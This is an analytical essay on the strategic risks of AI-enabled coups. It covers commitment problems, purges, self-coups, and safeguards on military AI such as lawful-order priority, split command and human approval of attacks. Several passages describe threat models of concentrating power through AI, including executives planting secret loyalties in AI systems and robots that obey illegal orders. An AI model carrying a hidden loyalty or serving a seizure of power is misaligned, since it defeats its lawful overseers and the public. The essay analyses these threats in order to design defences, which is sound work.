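A leader who fears that a rival will take over with advanced AI can join the race to build it, or can use their existing power while they still have it. They might dismiss rivals, postpone an election or bring the army under their personal control. A warning about AI-enabled coups could push them towards this even if they would have preferred the status quo, because they would learn from it that somebody may soon be able to remove them for good.

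### Why a deal may not hold

Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is always some way of sharing it that both would prefer. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that two sides who know each other's strength sometimes fight anyway because of a commitment problem, meaning that a deal would suit both but neither can trust the other to keep it later. The paper is mostly about wars between states, but it counts coups among the ways a group can lock in its share.

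Suppose a general could win a fight today, but the president will be much stronger in two years, when new and more loyal units are ready. The president offers the general a lasting share of power in return for peace. The general would accept if the offer were sure to last. But both know that the president will have no reason to keep honouring it once the new units are ready. If the most the president can hand over before then is worth less than what the general could take by force, the general will strike now.

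Let *d* be the fraction of the prize that a fight would destroy, and *Δ* the coming rise in the president's chance of winning one. If the shift is lasting and both sides care a great deal about the future, Powell shows that the general does better by striking now when:

Δ × (1 − d) > d

If a coup would destroy a fifth of the prize, the shift has to be larger than 25 percentage points. If it would destroy a twentieth, a shift of just over 5 points is enough. AI that made coups quicker and less bloody would therefore make smaller shifts in power dangerous. The same arithmetic applies to an advantage from moving first, where *Δ* is the gap between a side's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if the other side does.

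Better information does not solve a commitment problem. In the 1930s the British government was unsure what Adolf Hitler wanted and made repeated concessions. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to give, and by Powell's account this made war more likely. Similarly, a president who learns exactly what an AI company's systems can do may become more alarmed.

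### When striking first pays

An incumbent usually has to guess whether a rival will make a move. In the following example, with invented figures, an incumbent can wait or strike. Waiting is worth 50 if no rival locks in power and 0 if one does. The incumbent believes that a rival will do so with probability *q*, so waiting is worth 50 × (1 − *q*). Striking succeeds with a chance of 0.4, which is worth 80, and otherwise costs 20:

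0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 20 = 20

Striking is better than waiting when 50 × (1 − *q*) is below 20, or when *q* is above 0.6. If a warning raises *q* from 0.4 to 0.7, the value of waiting drops from 30 to 15, and an incumbent who would have waited now strikes.

Now suppose that a safeguard, such as a rule that two independent commands must approve any large movement of troops, cuts the chance of success to 0.25. Striking is then worth only 5, and *q* has to exceed 0.9 before striking is the better choice. With *q* at 0.7, the same warning no longer gives the incumbent enough reason to strike. Warnings raise *q*, but adding a safeguard also raises the threshold that *q* has to reach. If the safeguard binds the rival too, it should also lower *q*.

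Each side's fear can also increase the other's. Suppose the incumbent thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is ambitious and will seize power, which is too low to justify a strike. The incumbent then realises that the rival has read the same warning and, even if it has no such ambition, has a one in three chance of striking out of fear. That raises *q* to 0.67 (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3), which is above the threshold of 0.6 but well below the 0.9 that applies with the safeguard.

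All this holds only if the safeguard is already working. If parliament announces a safeguard a year before it takes effect, nobody is protected during that year, and the people it would weaken have a reason to act before the year is up.

### Do new rival forces provoke coups?

Many rulers have tried to make army coups less likely to succeed by creating armed forces outside the army's command, such as presidential guards, militias or militarised police. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Counterbalancing should discourage coups if only their chance of success mattered.

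In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) tested this with new data on security forces around the world and sixteen case studies. The later book draws on more than 2,200 documents and other sources to cover 110 countries over fifty years, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021). Coup attempts against rulers who had counterbalanced were less likely to succeed, but no less common. The odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new security force.

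This may happen because a new guard takes time to recruit and train, so officers who expect it to weaken them can still act before it is ready. Officers may also resent losing money and status to the newcomers, an explanation that De Bruin's account of the book emphasises. The two explanations suggest different remedies. A ruler could ease resentment by compensating the army, but promises of compensation in later years would run into the commitment problem again.

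A third possibility is that rulers create new forces because they already sense a coup coming. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* points out that De Bruin cannot rule this out from the data. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. But one of De Bruin's cautionary cases is Ghana, where Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard and the army overthrew him in 1966.

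Counterbalancing has another cost. It works mainly because members of the rival force have a reason to resist, since they expect a new regime to disband or demote them. This makes it more likely that a coup will turn into a civil war. The Strategy Bridge contrasts the bloodless coup of 1963 in the Dominican Republic with the attempt of 1965, which did become one. (Splitting an army can also weaken it against foreign enemies, which matters for the next section.)

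Most proposed safeguards against AI-enabled coups would not create a new armed force, and a rule about who must approve an order would not eliminate anyone's job. The closest match would be a plan to give one agency its own AI-controlled troops, or to replace existing units with machines. De Bruin studied traditional military coups, not self-coups, in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. The results are a reason to introduce safeguards quickly and with little warning to those who would lose from them, but these differences make them a poor guide to how large the danger would be in an established democracy.

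### Do dictators purge when they are afraid?

Rulers can pre-empt too, by removing people who might overthrow them. If fear drives purges, a believable warning of a coup could trigger a purge. A theory described by Smith (2022) predicts something like this. In this theory, leaders who see a mass uprising as the main danger broaden the group whose support they rely on, which makes the country more democratic. Leaders who mainly expect a coup "autocratize" by shrinking that group. A warning about AI-enabled coups points to the second danger.

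But purging a strong rival is dangerous. In 1999 Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the replacement and took over the main state buildings within 17 hours. Idi Amin overthrew Milton Obote in Uganda in 1971 after Obote tried to weaken him. In *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, Sudduth (2016) uses these cases to ask why a dictator who fears a coup would risk provoking one. Sudduth argues that dictators mostly purge rivals who are temporarily weak.

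In Sudduth's model, the dictator first chooses how hard to purge, and the officers then decide whether to stage a coup at once or wait. They compare their chance of success now with the chance they would have later. The dictator can safely purge until the later chance falls to the present one. If officers have a 20 per cent chance today and expect it to recover to 40 per cent without a purge, the dictator can halve the later figure before they would do better to act now. If their chance is higher now than it would be later even without a purge, they strike even if the dictator leaves them alone.

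Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, using news reports to identify purges of military officers and security chiefs. Leaders carried out purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Those who had taken power in a coup were significantly less likely than others to be ousted in another coup during roughly their first three years, probably because their success had just shown how much support they had. They were also significantly more likely than others to purge during roughly their first six years. Leaders who had come to power in other ways were least likely to purge at the start, when they were most vulnerable. Overall, purges became more likely, and reached higher ranks, when the risk of a successful coup fell below its usual level for that country.

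These results are some comfort to anyone who publishes warnings, because they suggest that fear alone does not produce a purge. But Sudduth estimated coup risk from factors such as a leader's time in office and the state of the economy, and could not observe what the leader believed. Also, the dictator in Sudduth's model responds to a future danger by purging potential rivals while they are still weak. A warning about AI-enabled coups gives a ruler a motive to do the same, because it implies that people who are fairly harmless today, such as the head of an AI company, could be overwhelmingly strong in a few years.

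Officers facing automation are in the opposite position. If they expect AI-controlled weapons to replace their troops permanently, their chance of a successful coup will never be higher than it is now, so they gain nothing by waiting. A well-publicised plan to automate an army could therefore prompt an ordinary coup years before anyone could stage an AI-enabled one.

Outsiders can rarely tell why a particular purge happened. *Purges* (Goldring) finds that dictators purge to consolidate power, to punish disloyalty and to find scapegoats when the public is angry. On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking general, for unspecified violations of law and political discipline (Sudduth 2026, *Double-Edged Swords*). The announcement doesn't show whether Xi Jinping felt threatened or unusually secure.

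### Turkey in 2016

The plotters of the attempted coup in Turkey may have struck because they expected the government to move against them first. On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States, who denied any involvement. The council that decides on senior officers' promotions and dismissals was due to meet within weeks, and according to some accounts, officers with suspected links to Gülen expected it to remove them.

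If those accounts are right, the officers were in the same position as the general whose president had new units on the way. They could fight in July, while they still commanded troops, or wait until September, when they would have none. Erdoğan could not have reassured them with a promise, because he would have been free to break it once they had left their posts.

The expected purge explains when the officers acted better than it explains why. Erdoğan's government had been in open conflict with Gülen's movement since late 2013, and some officers probably wanted to remove Erdoğan whatever the council decided. Much of the evidence also comes from trials held by the surviving government, which had reasons to present the plot as the work of one organisation.

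Published warnings do not seem to have mattered much. Rumours of a coup had appeared in the press that spring, and the general staff had publicly denied them, but officers who expected to lose their jobs did not depend on newspapers for that information. On this account, a date and a list of names prompted them to act.

About 250 people died, not counting the plotters, and the attempt collapsed within a day. Erdoğan then removed over a hundred generals, according to Goldring. He also purged the public service, arrested political opponents and closed media organisations, according to Duck of Minerva. Purges have followed failed coups elsewhere too, according to *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*. A failed coup can thus give the incumbent an opportunity and an excuse to entrench.

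### What self-coups suggest

By one estimate, leaders attempted 148 self-coups between 1946 and the start of 2021, or about two a year. Of these, 110 took place in autocracies and 38 in democracies. Coups against a leader were more common, with one count listing 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010. The self-coup totals show that elected leaders sometimes try to seize more power, but not how many acted out of fear. They also leave out leaders who entrenched themselves legally.

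Individual cases give some idea of the motives. On 12 June 1975 an Indian court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament. Less than two weeks later her government declared a state of emergency, then jailed opponents and postponed elections. Gandhi was responding to a specific threat to her position and had a legal instrument ready to use. She held an election in 1977, lost it and left office. The consequence was three years in opposition before she won again in 1980.

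In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, saying it was necessary to protect the country from "anti-state forces". Members of the National Assembly got into the building and voted the decree down within hours, while many of the soldiers sent there held back. Yoon may have believed in the threat, or he may have needed an excuse to get around the opposition, which controlled the legislature. A report on AI-enabled coups could make a leader in the same position fear a coup, or give them an excuse to entrench themselves.

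### Who could act early with AI?

Only some of the people best placed to stage an AI-enabled coup could start entrenching themselves early. A head of state has the most options, because many useful steps are legal and look routine. A president could insist that the government's AI systems put presidential instructions first, or bring AI development under an agency whose head the president appoints, and defend either step as a precaution against a coup by someone else.

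Quiet steps like these change the calculation because the incumbent loses little if they fail. Suppose, with the waiting values from the earlier example, that a quiet step has only a 0.3 chance of leading to secure power but loses the incumbent 2 instead of 20 if it fails. It is worth 22.6 (0.3 × 80 − 0.7 × 2), which is more than the open strike, and it is worth taking once *q* exceeds about 0.55. A warning is therefore more likely to produce gradual entrenchment than an open strike.

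Company executives cannot seize a state that does not yet depend on their systems, but they might fear that the government will nationalise or break up their company. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive with a huge robot workforce stages a coup when the government tries to break the company up. This safeguard against private power provokes the coup because it comes when the company is already strong enough to resist. An executive could also prepare much earlier by giving the company's systems a secret loyalty as insurance, without having decided to use it.

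AI could raise the stakes for all of them by making victory permanent, which it seldom is in an ordinary coup. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the usual commitment-problem account of war does not specify how fighting solves the problem. The objection applies to coups too, since a general who takes power soon has to worry about other generals, and in Sudduth's data the protection that a successful coup gives its leader wears off within a few years. Forethought argues that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could replace even their closest allies with loyal AI systems. If so, striking first could solve the commitment problem permanently.

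Permanence affects several of the pay-offs at once, and they pull in different directions. The table continues the invented example.

| Change to the example | Value of striking | Striking pays when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 0.60 |
| Safeguard cuts the chance of success to 0.25 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Victory is worth 120 instead of 80 | 36 | 0.28 |
| A rival's victory is worth −30 instead of 0 | 20 | 0.38 |
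| A failed strike costs 50 instead of 20 | 2 | 0.96 |
| The three changes to the stakes together | 18 | 0.40 |
| The three changes to the stakes, with the safeguard | −7.5 | 0.72 |
| Peace is worth 100 instead of 50 | 20 | 0.80 |

Striking becomes more attractive when victory is worth more or defeat would be worse, and less attractive when a failed strike is punished more harshly. With these figures, the three changes together lower the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4, and the safeguard then raises it to 0.72. Different figures could reverse the net effect of the three changes, but an incumbent who takes quiet steps avoids most of the penalty for failure and still gets the larger gains from victory.

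The last row is more hopeful. If AI makes a country much richer, and incumbents expect to keep a good share of the gains under constitutional rule, they have more to lose from a fight. A warning that describes only the benefits of seizing power leaves out this reason for restraint.

### Would leaders rather protect one another?

In response to such fears, Forethought hopes that even powerful leaders will back rules that bind them all. Its reasoning relies on the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that preventing extreme concentration of power would benefit most powerful people, because they might otherwise lose to their rivals.

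The argument works well when the rivals are evenly matched. Suppose, as in the first version of the example, that shared power is worth 50 to each of five leaders, sole rule is worth 80, and living under someone else's rule is worth 0. Without protections, one of the five will end up in charge, with equal chances for each. Each can expect 16 on average (a fifth of 80), far less than the 50 they would get under mutual protection. A warning might help here, because leaders who had never thought about the danger have no reason to agree to protections.

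The reply fails once a leader can predict who is likely to win. With these figures, a leader with more than a 62.5 per cent chance of winning does better without protections. If permanent rule is worth 120, a 42 per cent chance is enough. A company well ahead of its competitors, or a president who already controls the army and is about to control the AI, could reasonably put their chances above either threshold. The reply also assumes that leaders want roughly the same things. A leader who values absolute power far more than a comfortable share of it would gamble on a much lower chance of winning.

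Even leaders who sincerely agree behind the veil may regret it later. A president who signs up to strict limits in 2026, when the outcome is uncertain, may find in 2029 that those limits are the only obstacle to permanent rule. The other signatories can foresee this commitment problem, so even if they believe the president is sincere when signing, they will trust the agreement only if the president could not easily cancel it.

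Forethought and 80,000 Hours both concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards Forethought proposes, but Forethought gives reasons to think they would still help. A government cannot change the terms of a contract with an AI company on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their say in decisions. It is also harder to find an excuse for removing a safeguard that barely reduces productivity. Above all, Forethought thinks many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came up.

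The point about opportunists is probably the strongest, and it applies to frightened incumbents as well as ambitious ones. A modest reduction in the chance of success can stop someone who would act only when *q* is high and success is likely. It is less likely to stop a leader who has already decided to stay in power no matter what, since that leader will treat each safeguard as an obstacle to remove before the next step.

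Expecting to lose power can also make leaders support limits on it. Powell includes insulating a policy from political opponents among the ways of locking in a share. A governing party that expects to lose the next election may do this to protect what it has achieved. It also has good reason to want independent courts, strict rules on government AI and several suppliers of military systems, because these limits will soon restrain its opponents. Its fear of being shut out for good then gives it a reason to support the constitution, provided it still expects the election to take place and thinks it could win a later one.

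## Do limits on state use of AI handicap democracies?

A leader who would otherwise accept limits on state use of AI may refuse them because of enemies abroad. If a democracy adopted limits that hostile autocracies did not, researchers who had campaigned for those limits could have helped to replace the risk of a coup with the risk of defeat in war.

This argument has four premises:

- The limit noticeably reduces what a state can do against a foreign enemy.
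- Autocracies do not accept limits that cost them as much.
- The resulting gap is large enough to decide who wins.
- No cheaper safeguard would protect the constitution as well.

All four must hold for the same limit. Some proposed limits would slow an army down and others would barely hinder it, so a single verdict on all limits would not be much use.

### What each limit costs

The table ranks six common proposals by how much they would handicap a democracy in a war against a foreign enemy, starting with the least. The ranking is a judgement, and the order could be different in a particular war.

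| Limit | Cost in a foreign war | What the leader loses |
|---|---|---|
| AI must put the law above any person's orders | Very low, unless it refuses lawful orders by mistake | Machines that will carry out illegal orders |
| No political use of AI at home | Very low, though the AI industry may lose some business | Surveillance of opponents and force against them |
| Several independent suppliers | Money and extra technical work, in return for a sturdier force | The chance to control everything through one company |
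| Split command | Time spent on coordination | The chance to act through one loyal commander |
| Human approval of lethal force | Slower attacks, and none where jamming cuts the radio link | The ability to use force without willing operators |
| Slower adoption | Every new ability arrives late | Very little, since the same powers arrive later |

Of the limits on state use of AI, slower adoption handicaps a democracy most in a war and protects it for the shortest time. It mainly gives people time to put the other safeguards in place, so it is useful only if they do so.

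Military AI systems that put the law first are at little disadvantage in a foreign war, because most orders there are lawful. A system that checks for legality would attack an enemy tank about as quickly as one that doesn't. But it might refuse a lawful order by mistake, or an enemy might trick it into refusing. If systems wrongly refused one order in a thousand, an army that gave them 50,000 orders a day would have 50 wrongly refused, some of which could be important. Designers could reduce this risk by having systems check only for orders that have no place in a foreign war, such as an order to surround their own country's parliament.

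A country could also end up without such a rule by accident. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots obey some illegal orders. Specifying this beforehand would not have made the robots worse at fighting.

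American policy only partly settles the question. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which directs the Pentagon to adopt AI that respects the chain of command. The memorandum defines this as the succession of people through whom authority passes "to accomplish a lawful objective". The limit to lawful objectives helps, but the definition leaves open who decides whether an order is lawful, and the chain starts with the president.

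Buying from several suppliers may even make an army stronger. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders faster purchases from several companies, for ordinary military reasons. If one company's system has a serious flaw, including a secret loyalty, the rest of the force can keep fighting. The suppliers have to be independent, though, because two products built on the same model could share a secret loyalty. Having many suppliers also does not protect against a president if all their systems put the president's orders first.

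The memorandum also seeks to prevent companies from disabling or changing AI systems that the armed forces depend on. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during a battle, but it conflicts with Forethought's hope that technology could enforce contract terms against a government. The law firm Crowell (2026) reads the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Such limits were the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

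### One command for military drones

Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The amount needed depends on whether anyone else can intervene.

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of robotic and autonomous weapons across the armed forces. The command would be a single four-star headquarters that takes over drone programmes now scattered among many organisations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command start work by 1 October.

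A new command of this type needs legislation. But the two officials who wrote the memo, who both report directly to Hegseth, added that if Congress passes none, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". So the command could acquire some of its powers before legislators had agreed on any conditions.

The plan makes military sense, because drones that each service buys separately may not work together, and the command's mission is as much about building cheap drones quickly as using them. The army, navy and other services will also set up their own component commands, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). That might leave control divided among several organisations, depending on who can give orders to the machines.

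Congress could keep the military benefit and still make the command harder to misuse. It could let one commander buy the drones, train their operators and direct them abroad, but require a second commander's agreement before large numbers of them operated inside the United States. This would not slow operations in a Pacific war, because the second commander's agreement would be needed only for domestic use.

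Requiring a second commander's approval would do less to stop a president who can give orders to both commanders. American nuclear weapons have the same gap. Since the 1960s, electronic locks have guarded against rogue officers by stopping crews from arming many warheads without a code from higher up, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. A safeguard against a self-coup has to require the agreement of someone the president cannot simply command or replace, such as a court or the leaders of the legislature.

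### Who has to approve an attack?

American policy does not require a human to approve every attack by an autonomous weapon, though many people believe it does. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that this phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

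The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required senior officials to review a proposed weapon thoroughly unless it qualified for an exemption. Before the revision, the CSIS commentary *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive did not ban such weapons or require a "human in the loop". Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the new version made the review easier to follow by adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the Pentagon to restrict its use of waivers, and objected that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

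A policy this permissive can hardly be a serious handicap, and it is also easy to change. In his memorandum, Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and to review it every year. He did not need a vote in Congress to do this. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). If Congress put such a rule into law, a president could not cancel it with a memorandum.

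A strict approval rule would be a greater handicap. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to check a target and approve an attack, so one person can handle three targets a minute. If 60 drones each find a target in the same minute, the army needs 20 operators to avoid a queue. A 20-second check would also be too slow for a system that has ten seconds to stop an incoming missile.

Operators can save time by approving several targets at once, though they decide less as the group of targets gets broader. The directive already counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. But if the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the approval still covers a lone tank a few miles away.

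Recent wars suggest when requiring human approval of targets is a handicap. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the final targets on their screens, while AI on board could adjust a drone's flight if it lost its radio link. The attack succeeded with humans choosing the targets, although aircraft on an airfield are easier to pick out than moving troops. Approval is a bigger problem when a drone loses its link before anyone has chosen a target. Russia's V2U drone, which it deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find and attack targets by itself where jamming blocks the radio.

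Some armies keep a human involved even when they don't have to. The American company Anduril makes drones that can carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. Autonomous weapons can misread their surroundings, hit the wrong target or be hacked, so an army would want part of the delay from human approval anyway, because it makes the weapons more reliable. None of these cases shows how much time approval takes in combat or how many battles the delay would change.

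Human approval guards against a coup because operators can refuse. A plotter who needs 20 people to approve attacks on a crowd has to find 20 who are willing. This protection weakens if the operators see only what the software shows them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If that software marks a protester as an enemy fighter, the operator may approve an attack without knowing that the target is a protester.

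A government could require stricter approval for using AI at home than abroad, which would avoid most of the military disadvantage for a country that fights its wars overseas. Ukraine could not use such a rule because it is fighting on its own territory. It would have to base the rule on who the target is, which is much harder for a machine to determine than where the target is.

### Do autocracies accept no limits?

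Trump's memorandum asserts that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but gives no examples. The V2U supports the claim about human oversight in Russia's case, if the reports about it are accurate.

China has publicly accepted at least one limit on state use of AI. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the American president, agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not include inspections, and it covers a decision that no ruler would be keen to hand to a machine. Still, it shows that an autocracy may accept a limit that suits its interests.

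Many of the limits that protect a constitution also protect a dictator from a coup. A ruler who worries about ambitious generals has good reason to prevent any one officer from controlling thousands of armed machines, to buy from more than one supplier, and to look for secret loyalties. The ruler will not want the machines to obey a court, but ignoring courts does not make an army fight better. The less burdensome limits may therefore put a democracy at very little disadvantage against an autocratic rival.

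An international agreement could deal with the limits that put democracies at a greater disadvantage. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not promise to make it binding, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the eventual rules could be optional. Any of the treaty's 128 member countries can block a decision.

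Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language in the talks. The dispute was therefore not simply between democracies that accept limits and autocracies that refuse them. An American official who rejects limits at home because rivals will not accept them has a weak argument if the United States is also resisting limits for everyone.

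Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would only partly protect against coups. It could require human control over attacks, but it would probably not specify whose orders a country's AI must follow at home. Other governments have little reason to negotiate about that, and a democracy can decide it without them.

### The price dictators pay for loyalty

Autocracies have often fought badly because their rulers were afraid of their own armies. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) argues that the threats a regime faces shape how its military handles promotions, training, command and information. A ruler who fears a coup promotes loyal officers over skilled ones and limits large exercises, where officers could plot together. He also takes decisions away from commanders in the field and discourages units from sharing what they know. These measures make a coup harder but also make the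 army worse at fighting.

Talmadge compared North with South Vietnam between 1963 and 1975, and Iran with Iraq during their war of 1980–88. Regimes that faced serious coup threats tended to waste their military strength. Regimes that had ambitious aims abroad and faced no serious coup threat tended to adopt the effective practices people associate with democracies. The differences also appeared within a single regime, over time or between units, so neither national culture nor a lack of weapons can fully explain them. Iraq, for instance, fought much better near the end of the war, after Saddam Hussein had given commanders more freedom.

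Loyal AI could free dictators from the trade-off between preventing coups and having an effective army. A ruler who trusted military AI systems could train them as thoroughly as possible, let them share all their information and allow them to make decisions on the spot, without fearing that this would help them plot. Democracies would lose an advantage, since most of them have not had to weaken their armies to prevent coups. This is one of the best reasons to worry about new limits on democracies' use of AI.

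But the ruler would first have to trust the machines, which other people build. Forethought warns that secret loyalties could be very hard to detect. A dictator who suspects the engineers might appoint trusted relatives to supervise them, stop systems from different suppliers from sharing data, and insist on approving important actions personally. These are the practices Talmadge describes, applied to engineers and software. Honest auditors could ease the suspicion, but auditors in a dictatorship may be afraid to report bad news. Democracies that set up audits should find it easier to get an independent opinion.

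Talmadge's finding also suggests that some safeguards could help a democracy fight. The damage comes from the fear of a coup, which elected leaders could also feel if one officer or company could use AI to seize power. They might then promote the most loyal officers and keep the best systems under their personal control. A rule that makes a coup difficult for everyone would give them less reason to do so. However, the book is about human armies, so this argument extends its logic to forces that no one has yet built.

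### What surveillance does for China's AI industry

Limits on domestic use might weaken a country indirectly by depriving its AI companies of a large customer. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether political control helps the AI industry in China and whether AI helps the government keep control. They studied facial recognition, combining records of local unrest, police purchases, and companies' new software and export deals. The records included 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog.

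Police in places that had experienced unrest bought more facial-recognition AI in the following quarter, as well as more high-resolution cameras. Agencies that had bought more of this AI later hired fewer police and shifted towards higher-skilled desk jobs, which suggests they were using it.

It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced unrest, because the police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the streets but not how much software the police already own. Weather that usually led to protests had a smaller effect in areas where the police had built up more AI. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, so the result is unlikely to be due to areas with more technology simply being calmer.

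The companies benefited as well. Beraja and colleagues treated a police contract as politically motivated if the area had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and some of these were for commercial customers. The chance that a company would begin exporting tripled. Contracts with other parts of government in the same areas led to less new software, and companies without contracts did not seem to suffer.

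These results partly support the worry about handicaps. The Chinese government's purchases strengthen both its hold on power and its AI industry, while a democracy that bans political surveillance gives up that source of demand. But politically motivated police contracts did not clearly benefit commercial software more than police contracts in calmer areas did. If that is true elsewhere, a democracy could get much of the industrial benefit from ordinary policing, without watching the opposition. It could also spend the money on something else. Beraja and colleagues give the example of the American military research that led to the internet.

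The study compares places and companies within China, so it cannot show that China gained on any democracy. Most of the new products were small improvements. Facial recognition in the 2010s is also a poor guide to today's most capable AI systems, which depend much more on computing power. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its innovation.

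### Would the gap decide who wins?

A country can lag in one technology without losing a war, because factories, allies, geography and nuclear weapons also matter. A country that starts two years ahead in AI is unlikely to lose a war because of a three-month safety review, but the same review could be disastrous in a close race if AI were improving very quickly.

How much a delay matters depends on the speed of progress. For example, if the usefulness of military AI doubled every year, an army that was three months late would have systems about 84 per cent as useful as it could have had. If usefulness doubled every month, the same delay would leave it with systems only an eighth as useful. Forethought thinks that AI capable of doing AI research could greatly speed up progress, and that the leading country might then come to dominate all others.

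Slower adoption would therefore do the most harm in the same circumstances that would make an AI-enabled coup easiest. Governments would have very little time to test a system before deploying it, and a strong reason to skip the tests. Rules about whom the AI obeys don't slow adoption if developers have written and tested them in advance, but they do if officials start arguing about them during a crisis.

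### Defeat abroad or capture at home

There is now a serious case for placing few limits on state use of AI. AI may soon make small leads decisive. Russia already seems willing to let drones choose their own targets, and no binding treaty is in sight. Loyal machines could rid dictatorships of their oldest military weakness just as democracies take on new limits. A leader who is ready to break the constitution will also ignore rules about AI, so the rules would mostly restrict people who were never going to stage a coup.

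The best reply is that citizens of a democracy captured from within also live under a ruler they cannot remove, much as they would after a foreign conquest. Falling behind is so frightening because AI might let one country dominate the others. That possibility also makes capture worse, since whoever seized power in the dominant country could end up ruling the others too.

A complete comparison has to include both dangers. Let *x* be the chance of defeat abroad and *c* the chance of capture at home if the country is not defeated. The chance of losing democracy one way or the other is:

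x + (1 − x) × c

The table applies this to three policies, with invented figures.

| Policy | Defeat abroad | Capture at home, if undefeated | Democracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Cheap limits only | 6% | 5% | 10.7% |
| Cheap and expensive limits | 14% | 3% | 16.6% |

In this example, the limits that raise the chance of defeat only slightly are clearly worth having, and would be until they raised it to 10 per cent. The limits that raise it much more do more harm than good. But this result depends on capture being a real danger. If the chance of capture were only 1 per cent without limits, and the milder limits halved it while still raising the chance of defeat from 5 to 6 per cent, the total risk would rise slightly, from about 6 to 6.5 per cent. Someone who expects coups in established democracies to stay as rare as they are now can reasonably oppose any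 limit that noticeably weakens the military.

The argument that usurpers ignore rules applies more to limits that exist only on paper, such as a directive the president can rewrite, than to limits built into the machines. A president can simply disregard a policy document, but would need time and skilled help to retrain thousands of weapons, and other people might notice.

Researchers can cause the harm they fear if they present all these limits as one package. A general who has good reasons to oppose a six-month delay may then oppose the rule on lawful orders too, and the country would lose a protection that barely weakens its military. Researchers would do better to argue for each limit separately and state how much it would weaken the military.

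Wartime exceptions should be just as specific. Letting the president suspend every limit in an emergency would please the army, but it would give a would-be dictator a reason to declare one. A narrower exception could let machines attack foreign forces without approval for each attack, while keeping the rules on lawful orders and domestic deployments in force throughout the war.

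## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show?

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of its Claude models. The limits ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Both cover powers that a leader might want in a self-coup, although Anthropic did not write either limit mainly to prevent coups. The dispute shows how a government can respond when a supplier insists on a limit.

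### From contract talks to a blacklist

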